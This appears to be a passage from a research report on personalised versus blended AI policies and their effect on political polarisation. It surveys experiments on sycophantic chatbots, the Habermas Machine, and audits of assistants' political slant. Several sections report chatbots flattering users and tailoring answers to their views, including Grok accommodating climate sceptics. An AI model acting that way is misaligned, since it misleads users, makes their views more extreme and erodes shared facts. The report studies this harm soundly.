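No published experiment appears to have assigned people to either group-specific policies or a blended one and then compared their attitudes. In the closest experiments, researchers instructed a chatbot to agree with people, challenge them or stay neutral.

An early one came from Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, who had 223 Americans research a topic such as universal healthcare with a search chatbot based on GPT-4. It supported their existing view, opposed it or stayed neutral. The study took about 20 minutes. Participants then wrote a short essay and rated their attitude again:

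| | Matching chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting minus opposing queries, as a share of all queries | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Supporting minus opposing sentences, as a share of the essay | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Shift towards own side on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the matching chatbot had a large effect on what people searched for, about one standard deviation. Its effect on their attitudes was smaller (0.39 standard deviations) and fell just short of statistical significance. Participants didn't see the matching chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, so users of a political group policy might not notice its slant.

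In a separate comparison with 115 people, even a neutral chatbot led to more one-sided queries than ordinary web search did, though it did not detectably change attitudes. People may look for support for their own views whether or not the policy reflects them.

Larger experiments found clearer effects on attitudes when the chatbot was instructed to agree. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people hold short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable ones and considered them unbiased. The study hadn't yet been peer reviewed in January 2026, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are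 “better than average”* (2026).

Ordinary assistants seem to polarise people less, or even to reduce polarisation. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions on topics such as investments, sharing money and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The researchers measured polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

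The ordinary chatbot reduced this difference by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, this gap rose to 59 points and polarisation was about the same as with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would polarise choices.

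In the attitude model, a chatbot can sound agreeable while giving people reasons to move towards the centre. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with right answers, which supports the explanation that its information outweighed its flattery. But most of their tasks weren't political, and people who disagree about an investment aren't rival groups.

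The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues also found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some of the models told to agree or disagree. For routing, it matters whether a group-specific policy would behave more like a standard model or one told to agree. Training it on preferences that reward agreement would make it more like a model told to agree.

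### Matching and hostility between groups

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied hostility separately from attitudes. They had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot in up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured affective polarisation as how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on scales from 0 to 100.

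The baseline for each comparison was a chatbot that shared the participant's party and opinion, which is what political routing would typically provide. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant reduced the difference in warmth by 5.3 points. One from the participant's own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own side. Both also made people think the parties were closer on the issue, but neither detectably changed people's own positions.

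Most of these effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the results don't show that the like-minded chatbot made anyone more hostile. They suggest that people routed to a like-minded policy would miss a small, short-lived improvement in how they see the other party. But participants found the like-minded chatbot the most satisfying, so a router trained on satisfaction would tend to choose it.

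In one experiment from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people talk for ten minutes with either a chatbot that represents the other party or an equally polite chatbot that discusses an apolitical topic. The first kind of conversation would count as misrouting in a routed system, but it might improve relations between the groups if users agreed to it.

Agreeable answers can also damage relationships outside politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. A policy that always takes its user's side could therefore set people against their friends and colleagues even if no political group became more extreme.

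### Evidence from Facebook and the Habermas Machine

A longer experiment on Facebook gives reason to doubt that like-minded content has large effects. For three months around the 2020 American election, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), they reported no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

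If group policies worked like a Facebook feed, the 1% column in the attitude model would be more realistic than the 10% column. But Facebook users had already spent years with like-minded content, and the experiment removed only part of it, so the result may be weak evidence of what happens when a new source is introduced. A chatbot can also respond to a person's own arguments. Timoneda cites an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, which suggests that a conversation can change minds more than a feed.

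There is also evidence that a well-made compromise can bring people together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question. The system drafts possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and chooses one with a voting rule. Members then criticise the statement and the system revises it.

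Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The system is a blend in this report's sense, but a more careful one than pooled preference training, because it models each person's preferences before combining them. Participants also knew they were looking for common ground and could object to the draft. A default answer from an ordinary assistant might not have the same effect, because users can't see from it that anyone disagrees.

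### What a single policy could do to public debate

The attitude model makes a central blend look good because it measures only the gap between groups. Ten exchanges shrink every difference of opinion to 35% of its original size, including useful disagreements within a group. If the blend's position is mistaken, everyone moves towards the same mistake, and fewer people are left to point it out.

Gârbacea calls this homogenisation and cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Some of those writers may have become better informed and less certain. Others may have kept their opinion but let the model replace it in the essay with a neutral position, which would make public argument less varied.

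A blend can also present one side's view as neutral. In the 80/20 population, the blend that maximises average reward gives users only the majority's favourite response, and they have no way to know that a fifth of users wanted the opposite.

Political tests of existing assistants show a similar pattern, though not necessarily for the same reason. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election and found that their answers tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. The exception was Grok, whose answers were tied between that party and the right-wing Moderates. In a system with many parties, the largest may still represent a minority of voters. In a similar test in the United States, every model leaned towards the Democrats, so group size probably does not fully explain the pattern.

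A developer could choose a blend by how much both sides approve of it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes this as a definition of neutrality and reports 208,152 ratings of AI responses from 7,434 people. It concludes that a model could keep the trust of people who disagree, but approval was lower when the user's question was politically charged. In the feedback example, the mixed response C would do well on this test because both groups value it at 0.7. Both sides might also approve of a comforting but false answer, so the test wouldn't show whether an answer was true.

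Finally, users who dislike the blend can switch to another model. Törnberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. 71% of participants went back to a model they had previously preferred. If each company then trains on feedback from its own users, the groups end up with different policies even without a router.

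How much this matters depends on how many people leave. In the attitude model, suppose some members of each group switch to partisan products as far apart as the extreme policies in the table, and everyone else stays with the central blend. After ten exchanges, the average gap would exceed the gap under matching group policies only if more than about 62% of users left. This assumes that routing would keep every user, and that people with average views are as likely to leave as people with extreme ones.

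Users might not leave in such large numbers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that a single model that adapts its answers to each user's politics could also reduce the pressure to switch, but it would still give different groups different answers.

### Routing style and keeping facts common

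A developer could instead give each group a policy with its own style and priorities but keep the factual claims the same. Asked about a carbon tax, one policy might begin with the cost to households and another with the effect on emissions, but both would include the same estimates of each. One could also be shorter and blunter than the other.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separately tested chatbots that validated people and chatbots that gave them facts supporting their view. Validation was the main reason people enjoyed agreeable chatbots, while one-sided facts were the main reason their attitudes became more extreme. A policy that adapted its tone but kept its facts balanced might therefore provide much of the enjoyment with less polarisation. But a warm tone could also make people trust the policy more, and so increase the effect of any remaining slant.

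Gârbacea would also personalise style but not facts. She puts value-laden topics in a separate category, where a system may personalise only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. The carbon tax example belongs in this category, because the order of the considerations can influence someone who stops reading after the first paragraph. Gârbacea also proposes requiring personalised systems to show people a range of viewpoints.

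A developer would need to check that the policies share the same facts. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic test that checks whether a response implies both the correct answer and the user's preference. A response that implies both counts as personalisation, and one that fits the preference but not the correct answer counts as sycophancy. The developer could send the same factual questions to every group policy and count how often each gives a sycophantic response.

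This would catch contradictions more reliably than omissions. An answer that correctly states the carbon tax's effect on emissions but omits its cost contains no false claim, yet one-sided presentations of this kind made attitudes more extreme in the experiments. The developer could list the main considerations for each question and require every policy to include them all. The test should also cover subjects absent from the training data, since the policies Törnberg and colleagues trained sometimes differed on those too.

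All of this requires someone to decide which questions have a correct answer. Timoneda points out that developers already do this when they write rules for their assistants, and that they disclose only part of the process. On climate change and Nazism, which he treated as settled, five of the six assistants mostly held their position whatever the user believed. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. On abortion, the assistants ranged from answering nearly everyone to answering nobody.

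Even the audit required debatable choices about neutrality. On Catalan independence, Timoneda scored advice to resolve the matter within the constitutional framework as leaning towards keeping Spain united. Someone who regards the constitution as common ground might call the same answer neutral. Neutrality is even harder to judge on many policy questions. For example, economists disagree about the factual question of how a minimum wage affects employment, and whether the effect is acceptable is a question of values.

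For such questions, every policy could give the same range of expert estimates and explain why the estimates differ. Only the presentation would vary between policies. This would avoid treating a disputed estimate as settled, but someone would still have to decide which experts to include.

If each group drew the boundary between fact and opinion, it could reclassify any inconvenient fact as an opinion, which would defeat the boundary's purpose. If the developer drew it, one company would have a great deal of influence and could change its mind without telling users. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, for example, the assistant stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservative ones, while its average position stayed about the same. Governments could draw the boundary instead, but they have their own interests in what counts as fact. China already requires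 AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

The arrangement would be more defensible if the developer published the questions it treats as factual, the evidence for each answer and any later changes, and let outside reviewers with different politics challenge them. Reviewers could then test every group's policy on the same questions and compare the answers.
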